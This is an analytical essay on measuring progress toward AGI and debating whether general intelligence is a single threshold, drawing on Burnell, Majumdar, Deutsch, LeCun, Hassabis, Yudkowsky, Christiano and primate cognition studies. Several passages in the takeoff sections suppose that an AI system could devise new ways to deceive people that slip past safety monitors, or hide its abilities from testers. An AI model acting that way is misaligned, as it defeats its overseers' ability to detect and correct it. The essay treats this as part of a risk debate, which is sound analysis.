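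Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a different reasoning test. This evidence is weak because Fourati uses a different test for each model, and there is no reason why the percentage of puzzles a system solves should equal its percentage of progress toward general intelligence. Scores on such tests also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026.

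Fourati is right that a single average hides too much, and accepts that no single number, including the proposed score, can fully capture general intelligence. But averaging over values of p from −1 to 1 is a compromise between leniency and severity, not an empirical finding about minds. Someone who thought abilities were closer to indispensable could choose a lower range and report a much lower score for the same system.

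### Profiles without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) avoids the problem by not computing a total. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and self-restraint. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones.

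A tester would give an AI system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States) would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these adults the system outperforms in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues describe three patterns such a profile might show. A system below the median in at least one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties should do well in many real settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would want to scrutinize that last result further before drawing conclusions.

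They interpret the all-above-median pattern as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of people across all ten. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would fall below the median in all of them. If they were perfectly correlated, half would. Human abilities are positively but imperfectly correlated, so the share lies between the two. The same arithmetic gives the share of people who are *above* the median in everything, so most adults would fail this standard, and a system that passed it would have more even abilities than a typical person.

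A combined verdict depends on which abilities researchers include, and this list differs from the 2025 one. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and they recommend measuring it separately. Dropping speed from the 2025 list would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%. Burnell and colleagues also treat social cognition as a separate faculty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social abilities across several headings.

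To place a system on the memory scale, a tester still has to combine its results on many memory tasks into one number, so a high score for remembering stories could hide an inability to remember faces. Burnell and colleagues mention that statistical models could combine the results better than simple averages. They have not yet profiled a real system, and they say good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

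Hendrycks and colleagues say an attached search tool masks a weakness, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. The choice of what to test can change the score substantially. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. The same underlying model scored 99.9% when its setup kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when the standard setup discarded it after each move.

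Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people might later look back on it as the model that created AGI. The organisation behind the benchmark replied that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzle worlds lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. A profile on the DeepMind model would make clear which abilities the two sides were arguing about, though it would not settle the argument.

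### Is human level a well-defined property?

All these schemes compare machines with people. In *The Relativity of AGI*, published in January 2026, Angshul Majumdar argues that human level is "a sociological comparison" and cannot define AGI. People vary, and he adds that they are not general in any formal sense either. They are good at the tasks their surroundings and culture prepared them for, but they fail at large sums that are trivial for a computer.

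Majumdar would replace it with a definition that specifies the tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. Generality is then the expected score on a task drawn at random:

G = E[Π(τ, A; B)].

Here τ is the task, A is the system, B is its budget of computing power, time and tools, and Π is its performance. This is an average weighted by how often each task occurs. A stricter measure is the score the system reaches on all but a fraction δ of tasks.

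If each of the ten abilities stands for an equally common kind of task, the even system reaches 60 whatever δ is. The uneven system reaches 100 if the user can tolerate failure on 40% of tasks, but 0 if the user can tolerate only 30%. If the user's work involved only the uneven system's six strong abilities, the system would do it perfectly. So we can't say how general the uneven system is without specifying what it is for.

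Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. If performance runs from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks changes the average by at most 0.01, so this can only happen to a system that was already near the threshold. Any test with a pass mark is sensitive in the same way.

The broader argument succeeds against anyone who says "human level" without specifying the comparison. It is less effective against Burnell and colleagues, who decline to add the results into one score. Their comparison is sociological, but it is precise enough to use because they specify the people and require the same tasks and conditions for both sides.

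Sarma and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that AGI is not a coherent thing to forecast because abilities are so uneven and nobody agrees how to combine them. They reply that if AGI means performing *all* tasks at the level of a human expert, the definition is coherent however uneven the abilities are. An uneven system has not yet reached that level on every task. This amounts to judging a system by its weakest ability, so there is no need to decide how much weight each ability gets.

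The reply is correct, but an "all" rule still needs a list of tasks and a standard for "expert", and adding a task to the list can only make the test harder to pass. The reply also doesn't answer the objection for looser definitions, such as the one Sarma and colleagues mostly use, which requires only *most* economically valuable work.

An "all" rule also gives little idea of how close a system is to passing. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%. If those domains are unrelated skills that nobody has yet trained it on, the developer may need only more of the same work. If the system fails at all of them because it lacks one underlying ability, the 80% is very little help in predicting when it will succeed at the rest.

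## Why might general intelligence be a single threshold?

One missing ability could explain why a system succeeds in 80% of domains and fails in all the rest. Defenders of the threshold model think this is the ability to build a model of anything that can be modelled, and then to plan with it. They argue that no system can have this ability in part. Their argument starts from computers, about which mathematicians have proved something similar.

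### What Turing-completeness means

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. He showed that one such machine can do the work of any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. A system is *Turing-complete* if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. A laptop is Turing-complete except that its memory is limited, while a simple pocket calculator can't run every program even with unlimited time.

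A small addition can turn a limited machine into a general one. A machine that checks strings of letters using a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can't tell whether a run of *a*'s is followed by exactly as many *b*'s, because a long enough run exceeds what its states can count. It can do this if it also has a stack, which is a pile of notes where it can reach only the top one. It adds a note for each *a* and removes one for each *b*. It still can't check for equal runs of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s. With a second stack it can do that, along with everything else that any computer can do. A third stack may save time, but it doesn't let the machine solve any new kind of problem.

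### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from computers to minds goes roughly as follows:

1. Some important capacities are all-or-nothing, as Turing-completeness is.
2. Human thought is universal in a similar sense. People can model anything that can be modelled, within limits of time and memory.
3. Any agent that copes with a large and unfamiliar world needs this ability.
4. Modelling is not enough. The agent also needs a planner that can use any model it builds.
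5. A system either has this combination or lacks it, and a system that gains it starts to work in a different way.

Premise 1 is true of computers, and defenders add an example from probability theory. A few simple requirements for consistent reasoning under uncertainty lead only to the ordinary rules of probability, so there may be only one correct way to do some kinds of thinking. But people constantly break the rules of probability and still manage their lives. A rough version of the correct method seems to be enough for a mind to get by, which is a problem for the view that partial versions don't count.

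Premise 2 relies on the human habit of grouping things into larger units. A chess player sees a long run of moves as a strategy, and an economist sees a mass of traders as a market. The larger unit follows different rules from its parts, but people learn those rules too. Grouping lets them think about systems too big to hold in mind piece by piece, and when they can't remember everything, they can use pen and paper. Defenders conclude that humans can understand any kind of thing and are limited only in how much they can handle.

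The word "universal" is ambiguous here. A patient clerk with enough paper can carry out any computer program by hand, one step at a time, so people are clearly universal in the programs they can carry out. But the clerk need not understand what the program does. If it controls a power station, the clerk might fill notebooks for years without learning that power stations exist. The argument depends on people being universal in what they can understand, and the ability to carry out any program by hand does not establish that.

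Defenders also argue that if people had only a fixed stock of concepts, parts of nature should baffle us permanently. For example, we should see octopuses carry out sequences of actions that reliably succeed for reasons no human can work out. Instead, biologists can usually explain how an animal gets what it wants, even when its skill exceeds ours. This evidence supports premise 2 only weakly, because a process beyond human understanding would look to us like noise or an unsolved problem.

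Premise 3 starts from the fact that an agent is part of the world it has to understand, so it can't hold the whole world in its head. It needs short summaries that leave out most of the detail. The world has many regularities that make such summaries possible, but an agent can't know in advance what the next useful summary will look like. For example, the concepts of chemistry are little help with geopolitics. Defenders infer that an agent must be able to model anything at all, but that is too strong, since a crow faces the same problem and gets by with far less modeling ability. The premise is more plausible for an agent that must cope *anywhere*, including in sciences that do not exist yet.

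Premise 4 is the most original part of the argument. If somebody wiped all memory of noughts and crosses from your mind, told you the rules and gave you an hour to think before you played against a machine that moves at random, you would probably win easily. You might imagine some practice games, but you wouldn't begin them with random moves, because you would see fairly quickly from the rules that the centre square is a good one to take. On the threshold view, you would be using general intelligence, in the form of a planner that needs only a description of a new situation, with no practice in it, real or imagined. A mind without such a planner could form new concepts but couldn't use them until trial and error had taught it what to do.

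The fifth premise explains why defenders were unimpressed by the language models of 2023. If you tell a language model that a nonsense word stands for −1 and ask it for a sum using that word, it will get the answer right. It has learned something from the prompt, but perhaps only by filling a slot in a procedure that training had already built. Defenders suggested that language models do everything this way, with slots inside slots, up to very abstract procedures such as "do mathematics" or "write in this person's style". A system with enough of these procedures could handle nearly any request without ever creating a new one. This account is coherent, but it was a conjecture about how actual models work, and defenders admitted that the models' outputs made them check their assumptions nervously.

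### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch reached a similar view by another route in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Eliason's notes on the book quote its central claim, that all progress has come from a single human activity, the search for good explanations. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". In his view there can be only one type of person, so an alien or a machine that could create explanations would be a person in the same sense that we are. It might think faster or remember more, but we could in principle understand anything it understood.

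*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic account, derives this from the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any possible computation. In an article on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch himself argues that a computer can in principle emulate any physical object in as much detail as anyone likes, and that AGI must therefore be possible, since a brain is a physical object.

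This is a good argument that *some* program could do what a brain does, but a much weaker one that a brain can explain everything. Universal hardware can run a narrow program, such as a weather forecasting program that explains nothing outside meteorology, so Deutsch needs a separate reason to think that the program in human heads is universal. His reason is largely the record of science since the Enlightenment, which is impressive but finite.

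Deutsch also explains how universality arises, through what he calls the "jump to universality". One example, highlighted in Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, is the discovery by Gödel and Turing in the 1930s that a single machine could perform any computation. Another is written numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. People who only wanted a tidier way to keep accounts could have ended up with such a system. So small improvements can lead to a sudden gain even if nobody is aiming for it.

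Critics object that numerals, computers and explanations are "universal" in three different senses, so a jump in one is little evidence about the others. This objection is hard to answer, because nobody has defined universal explanation as exactly as Turing defined universal computation. Critics also object that no real system has infinite reach, so there is nothing infinite to jump to. This is easier to answer. A finite notebook limits which numbers an accountant can write down, but the notation sets no limit, and the accountant can write larger numbers in a bigger notebook.

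Deutsch (2012) states an extreme form of the threshold model in *Creative blocks*. He argues that the function that distinguishes human brains from all other physical systems is qualitatively different from every other function, and that programmers can't specify it as they specify other features of a program. At about the same time, he judged that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. That judgement makes sense only if better performance is not progress towards AGI.

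People who accept the threshold model can still disagree about what to do. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues for letting an AGI form its own conjectures freely. Others expect the first AGI to be extremely dangerous and think developers may get only one chance to make it safe.

### When the mechanism forms and when its effects show

Defenders say the general mechanism might be weak at first because it has little computing power, because older habits overrule it, or because the rest of the system isn't yet set up to use it. Humans had brains of modern size for many thousands of years before anyone founded a city. Defenders therefore distinguish when the mechanism forms from when its effects later show, and call a system between the two a "weak" general intelligence.

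Defenders doubt that this gives developers time to study the new mechanism while it is harmless, because the behaviour of a weak general intelligence still comes almost entirely from its old habits. Suppose a safety team builds a tool that raises an alarm whenever the system uses the parts it normally uses to deceive people. The tool may work in every test, but once the general mechanism is stronger, the system could work out a new way to deceive people that uses none of those parts.

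The interval might also be very short. Language models already have a great many skills and a lot of computing power. If a developer found a small change that added a general planner, the planner could use all of this, and both moments could fall within a few steps of one training run. So the theory allows a delay of thousands of years in one case and almost none in another. It may well be right about both, but because it is compatible with such different delays, a delay that fits is only weak evidence for it.

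One critic asked why the jump should carry a system far past human level. If anything has the mechanism, humans do, yet most of us could not take over the world. If the jump can end at or below our level, developers can make mistakes and learn from them. Defenders reply that a machine need not share the limits of a human brain, which can't add to its own hardware and has little power to rewrite its instincts. They see no reason for an AI system to stop at the same point, particularly if its developers fail to recognise what they have built and keep training it.

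The critic then suggested increasing a system's resources very slowly and testing it at every step. Defenders accept that this could work in principle, but they worry that testers would miss a weak general intelligence, and that by the time its abilities became obvious, it would be good at deceiving them.

### Objections from computer science

Turing-completeness is very easy to achieve. Programmers have built Turing-complete computers that have only one type of instruction, and even a simple rule for colouring a row of cells black or white can be Turing-complete. Ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades without being generally intelligent. If general intelligence is similar, its threshold might also be easy to pass, and nearly all the interesting differences between minds that have passed it would be in memory, speed and knowledge.

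Defenders of the single-threshold model reply that general intelligence is a separate planner that depends on Turing-complete modelling and is therefore also all-or-nothing. They add that such a planner is useful only with a rich model of the world, which would explain why the small neural networks of the 1990s did not develop one.

The inheritance claim doesn't follow, because a planner could depend on an all-or-nothing ability and still come in better and worse versions. A car can't drive without an engine, which it either has or lacks, but its top speed is still a matter of degree. Similarly, a planner might use most new concepts well but fail with those that involve probability. Defenders have so far mainly offered their analogy, but they need an independent reason why a planner must accept every kind of concept or else be fundamentally limited.

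A second objection is that researchers already have universal planners, and these have been a disappointment. The best known is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far. It gives a program of length L bits a weight of

2^(−L),

so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all these programs. No agent could be more general, because every world that a computer could simulate is somewhere on AIXI's list.

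No computer can run AIXI exactly, and even modest versions of its search would take far too long. One hundred bits can store only about a dozen letters, but there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of that length or shorter. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 80 trillion years. Researchers have built cut-down approximations, but their gains have not matched those from other improvements in AI. The critics conclude that the important gains come from the slow accumulation of good concepts, habits and facts, rather than from universality. They explain the gap between humans and other animals in the same way, by language and culture.

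Defenders reply that general intelligence is a method for producing such improvements *efficiently*, without searching through everything, and that language and culture could not have arisen without it. Requiring efficiency answers the objection from AIXI, but it makes a single threshold harder to defend, because efficiency comes in degrees. A method might find a good strategy for a new game in an hour, a week or a century, and Turing's theorem doesn't single out any point on that scale.

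### Smooth growth that ends in a break

A more sympathetic critic accepts that universality is all-or-nothing but denies that anything dramatic has to happen when a system acquires it. Underlying traits, such as the complexity and generality of a system's learned habits, may increase steadily until they are good enough for the system to count as universal. Systems just before and just after that point would be nearly the same, and what developers had learned from one would apply to the other.

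Defenders answer that crossing the threshold starts a feedback loop. Before crossing, a system needs outside correction, through experiments or more training, to form good habits in a new field. Afterward, it can invent a concept, use that concept to invent another, and continue without help. The sum used for self-improvement, 1/(1 − r), is also a simple model of this loop if r is the average number of further useful concepts that each new concept leads to. The total is finite while r is below 1 and has no limit once r reaches 1.

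That formula adds up an endless chain. Over a limited number of steps n, the total is n when r is exactly 1, and otherwise

(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

| r | Total after 100 steps | Total after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 170 | 2.1 million |

After 100 steps, the system with r = 1.01 has less than three times as many concepts as the system with r = 0.99. After 1,000 steps, it has about 21,000 times as many. So a tiny difference in a smoothly changing trait can decide whether growth runs out. An observer might hardly notice the difference for a long time, so the model also reproduces the delay between crossing the threshold and its visible effects.

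Even so, the break need not come as a surprise. A developer who measured r at 0.9, then 0.95, then 0.98 would have good warning of what was coming. For the warning to fail, r itself would have to jump, or nobody would have to know how to measure it. (At present nobody does.)

Critics also doubt that this loop would be stronger than existing ones. AI systems already help researchers build better AI systems, and this doesn't require crossing a threshold. Defenders think a system reasoning by itself would be faster because it wouldn't have to wait for experiments. They suspect that existing data are enough to settle many unanswered scientific questions, and they cite protein folding, where AI found better methods than people had. The example is fair, but AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. How much a system could discover without new experiments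 probably varies a lot from one science to another.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

All of this assumes that human intelligence is general. Two of the best-known people in AI argued about that in public in December 2025, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search many possible sequences of moves.

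Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system's design lets it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and today's large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

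LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which distinguishes universal intelligence from general intelligence. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the phrase, is the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. LeCun and his co-authors deny that people have either. Even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, which they consider far from obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots.

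A mind can learn only a tiny share of all possible tasks. Suppose a task is to give the right yes-or-no answer for every combination of ten yes-or-no facts. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tasks, or about 10³⁰⁸. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But nearly all of these tasks are patternless lists of answers that nobody will ever need, and the only way to learn one is to memorise it. A mind that could learn every task with a reasonably simple pattern would still cover almost none of the total, and most people would call it general. So the count shows only that a general mind couldn't learn every possible task, and few people claim that it could.

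The point about blind spots is a stronger objection. Even if nobody has found anything people can't model, we would also expect that if people were specialised and unaware of it.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accept that finite brains specialise, but they disagree about whether to call an ability "general" if it would need unlimited time and memory. Neither answer supports the threshold model much. If LeCun is right, people haven't crossed a threshold of generality, and an AI system could become very powerful without crossing one either. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks and how many kinds it can learn, both of which come in degrees. If Hassabis is right, today's AI models have already crossed the threshold, as people have, so it can't be what separates them from us.

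LeCun does share one idea with defenders of the threshold, that real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, from May 2026, reports that he thinks current language models aren't intelligent for this reason. The game of noughts and crosses was meant to illustrate a similar idea.

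### What would count against the threshold model?

If a weak general intelligence is so hard to recognise from outside, few observations of behaviour will bear on the threshold model. An observation can favour one model over another only if the two models give it different probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (probability under the threshold model ÷ probability under the staged model).

Suppose a long run of smooth progress has a probability of 0.9 under the staged model and 0.5 under the threshold model. Someone who began with even odds should, after seeing such a run, lower their probability for the threshold model to about 36%. But if defenders of the threshold model also expect smooth progress with a probability of 0.9 until the mechanism shows itself, the same run favors neither model.

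Defenders of the single-threshold view have proposed some tests, with reservations about each. In one test, someone invents a board game about as complex as chess and explains the rules to an AI system in words. A system without general intelligence should play worse than an average person who is learning the game for the first time. If a system passed and its abilities did not then explode, that would count against the view. But the defender who proposed this test doubted that anyone could specify a game different enough from all known games, and expected not to trust the result.

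GPT-6 Astra's best result on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to a pass, though these are small puzzle worlds. No runaway growth has followed, which counts against the version of the threshold model in which a leap comes soon after the threshold is crossed. Someone who expects a long delay, or who thinks the training data contained similar puzzles, can discount this evidence.

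In another test, a developer trains a system only on what people knew up to some date, then checks whether it can make the scientific discoveries that came later. If the gap between that date and the discoveries is short, the system might succeed by combining two known ideas that no single person happened to know, which defenders would not count as new thinking. If the gap runs from 1940 to 2020, only a genius could pass, so failure would prove nothing. A gap in between might work, or the developer could remove one whole field, such as computational complexity theory, from the training data and give the system the problems that led people to invent it. Defenders accept that such tests are worth developing but doubt that anyone can find the right gap.

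In 2023, defenders of the single-threshold view could also point out that language models had made no scientific breakthroughs. AI systems have since produced original results in mathematics and science, so defenders can no longer cite this as evidence. They can say that the new results only combine old ideas, but they would then need to explain how they can tell, and whether most human discoveries do more than that.

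A critic asked how defenders of the threshold view know that people are generally intelligent. One defender relied mostly on looking inward and assuming that other people are similar, with the theoretical argument and the lack of counterexamples as further support. The critic thought a better reason was that people do science. If doing science is good evidence of general intelligence in people, it should also be good evidence in machines, and testers could then recognise a general intelligence from outside. Otherwise, the case for the threshold rests on introspection, which is known to be unreliable about how minds work.

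Defenders of the threshold model put the most trust in tests that look inside the system. No defender has yet defined the general planner precisely enough to search for it, but with such a definition, researchers could check whether one part of a network does the planning in every new domain, and whether that part formed abruptly during training. If they found many partial planners, each good with some kinds of concept and poor with others, that would be strong evidence against the threshold model.

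## What does the difference between humans and other apes show?

Humans are the only species that does science, which gives defenders of a single threshold one real example of crossing it. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, and humans have since landed on the Moon. If a modest change to an ape's brain made that possible, a modest change to an AI system might have similarly large effects.

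### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, attributes most of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence to better algorithms (ways of processing information). Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he doubts that size explains much, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly under strong selection pressure. If a larger brain had been enough to turn an early hominid (a member of the human line) into a person, the change should have taken much less than five million years.

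He also argues that these improvements made larger brains more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and further thinking brought little benefit, evolution should shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps in the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead. In the same way, cheaper lighting can lead people to use so much more light that their bills rise.

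The fourfold increase in brain size over five million years is good evidence that extra thinking continued to be useful, but it doesn't show that any single step was large. If a generation lasts 25 years, the increase averages about 0.0007% per generation. Abilities may have grown at a different rate.

By 2021, Yudkowsky's argument relied less on a special invention in the human line. The researcher Ajeya Cotra restates his position in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a transcript of online discussions from that year. By Cotra's account, he thinks an algorithmic innovation somewhere between the dinosaurs and some primate or bird allowed brains in those lines to scale better, and he does not claim that there was a giant one between chimpanzees and humans. Cotra asks why the corresponding innovation in AI should still be to come, and suggests that it might have been the neural network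 or backpropagation, the standard method for training one.

Carl Shulman, another participant, suggests that the early innovation may have been in the brain's hardware. Brain mass rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. Ten times as many neurons would therefore make a rodent brain about 40 times as heavy, but a primate brain only about 13 times as heavy. Primates could add neurons with a smaller increase in brain mass than rodents, and humans may have added the most. That would fit the staged model better than the threshold model.

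Yudkowsky's main point holds either way. Chimpanzees share nearly all of our biology but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world, so a design can be very similar to a powerful one and still be much less powerful. He concludes that AI systems might reach roughly chimpanzee level without being worth much, then improve very quickly once they could think in a fully general way.

### Christiano's reply

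The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) replied in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology. Chimpanzees survive by finding food, avoiding danger and dealing with other chimpanzees. Being better at science or at building on one another's knowledge would have done little to help them survive, so simple changes that would have improved these abilities could go unused for millions of years. The abilities improved quickly once circumstances made them valuable.

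AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If a simple change would make a system much more useful, they should find it early, while the system is still weak, and then improve it bit by bit. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, though abilities that nobody is selecting for may jump. Similarly, if car manufacturers ignored fuel economy for decades and the price of petrol then tripled, fuel economy would improve abruptly, because engineers would not yet have made the easy improvements.

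Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that this explains why the leap came late in evolution, but there was still a leap. Evolution had time to make only a limited number of genetic changes between the common ancestor and us, and those changes made physics, chemistry and computer programming possible together. So there must be small changes in design that bring many abilities at once, and AI developers could come across one too. The disagreement therefore depends on whether useful halfway versions exist. Even strong selection for usefulness won't make progress smooth if a mind with half of the crucial change is no more useful than a mind with none.

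*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides Christiano's reply into two claims: that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would greatly improve their systems. The essay gives these claims very rough probabilities of 50% and 30%. If the reply needs both claims and they are independent, its chance of being right is 15%.

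The second claim is doubtful because researchers overlook things. Many dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book criticizing them. Developers also leave most of a modern system's design to the training process, so they may not see what the system lacks. And if they can't measure the ability they want, they may train for something easier to measure and hope the ability comes with it. In that case their position would be more like evolution's than Christiano suggests.

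*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a response to the essay, says the first claim is almost obvious, since humans evolved somehow. It argues that the real issue is whether developers would miss such changes. Developers have one advantage over evolution because they already know that human abilities are worth having, but they know much less about how to produce them.

### A difference of degree or of kind?

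The argument assumes that there was a leap to explain. Charles Darwin thought the mental difference between humans and other animals was "one of degree and not of kind", and most psychologists who compare species have since agreed. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that he was wrong. They accept that animals are good at learning about things they can perceive, including how those things are related, but they believe that only humans can reason systematically about relations between relations.

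For example, a preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. Penn and colleagues think this one difference explains much of what is special about human language, logic and culture, and why people can reason about causes they can't see, such as gravity or another person's beliefs.

Some animals seem to pass tests of this ability. In one test, an animal sees a pair of identical pictures, AA, and has to choose BB rather than CD. If it sees two different pictures, EF, it has to choose GH rather than JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed versions of this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger groups of pictures.

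Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass just by noticing how much variety each display contains. The usual measure of variety is entropy. For n pictures that all differ, it is

H = log₂ n.

A set of sixteen different pictures has an entropy of 4 bits, a set of two different pictures has 1 bit, and a set of identical pictures has 0, however many there are. An animal that relies on variety should therefore easily tell sixteen different pictures from sixteen identical ones, but have more trouble telling two different pictures from two identical ones.

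In a 2001 experiment described by Penn and colleagues, two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. This is persuasive evidence about how those two baboons solved the task, but weaker evidence that no animal can understand sameness, especially since the variety in a display affects people's answers too. Most people, however, still draw a sharp line between "all the same" and "not all the same".

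The journal published *Darwin's mistake* together with replies from other researchers. *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (Bownds, 2008) describes the replies as mostly vigorous opposition with some support, and notes that several cite flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) points out that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought. Animals might do better if given the same experiences, in which case experimenters have been comparing educated humans with uneducated animals.

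The most important reply for the threshold model is *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), which argues that the human mind looks so separate because all our closest relatives are extinct, and that it is premature to trace the whole difference to one trait. The history of languages shows how missing intermediates could create this appearance. Latin changed into French so gradually that no parents spoke Latin while their children spoke French, but someone who had only a Roman speech and a modern French newspaper might imagine a sudden break.

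This reply shows only that the gap could have opened gradually. Fossils show how big a skull was, and stone tools show some of what its owner could make, but we can't tell from either whether the owner could understand an analogy. Penn and colleagues accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, and they describe the discontinuity as a difference in how closely each species approximates an ideal symbol-using system. So a person could accept their account of living animals and still believe that our ancestors acquired relational reasoning in many small steps.

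### The same tests for apes and young children

If humans differed from apes by having more general intelligence, we might expect even young children to do better than apes at almost everything. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same set of tasks, now called the Primate Cognition Test Battery, to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, this was the largest sample of great apes that comparative psychologists had ever tested.

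*The lemur baseline*, a later study that used the same battery, lists ten physical tasks and six social ones, which fall into six groups.

| Area | Group | Tasks | What the tasks involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Space | 4 | finding hidden objects after they move |
| Physical | Quantities | 2 | comparing and adding amounts |
| Physical | Causality | 4 | using tools, and locating food from a noise or shape |
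| Social | Social learning | 1 | copying a person's solution to a problem |
| Social | Communication | 3 | using pointing and other cues |
| Social | Theory of mind | 2 | following a gaze, understanding what someone intends |

The children beat both ape species on most of the social tasks but not on the physical ones. This is hard to explain if people are born with a much better all-purpose mind. It fits the view that human children start with a special talent for learning from others, which then lets them acquire their other abilities.

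But the children were only two and a half, and a test at that age would miss relational reasoning that might develop later as their brains mature. The social tasks also used a human partner for every species, so only the children interacted with their own species. The social learning group contains only one task, which is weak support for a theory about the importance of social learning.

Later studies raise doubts about how well the battery measures ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that monkeys did about as well as apes, although their brains are much smaller. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a study in which 37 parrots from four species often scored no better than chance, even though the same species had done well in earlier research. The parrots matched chimpanzees on the social tasks but did worse on the physical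 ones.

When a parrot scores at chance, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or didn't understand the task. The same may be true of some of the apes' low social scores. The contrast between social and physical tasks is still informative, because apes that were confused by being tested should have done badly at both. The contrast would be more convincing if the apes had also taken the social tests with ape partners.

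### Culture as the explanation

Many researchers explain the human leap by *cumulative culture*, in which each generation learns what earlier generations knew and adds to it. Spacecraft engineers, for example, depend on mathematics, metallurgy and writing that other people developed over thousands of years. A human without any of this inherited knowledge would be much less impressive. *Chimpanzee material culture* describes the technological gap between chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers as "surprisingly narrow", at least for getting food. Chimpanzee communities also have different sets of tools, and differences in their surroundings only partly explain this variation.

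Small differences in how accurately a species copies skills can have large effects. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and passes it on to one other learner, the average length of the chain is

1/(1 − p),

counting the inventor. At 90% accuracy, a skill lasts for an average of 10 people, and at 95% it lasts for 20. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses this doubling to suggest that culture may become useful quite abruptly as a species gets better at copying.

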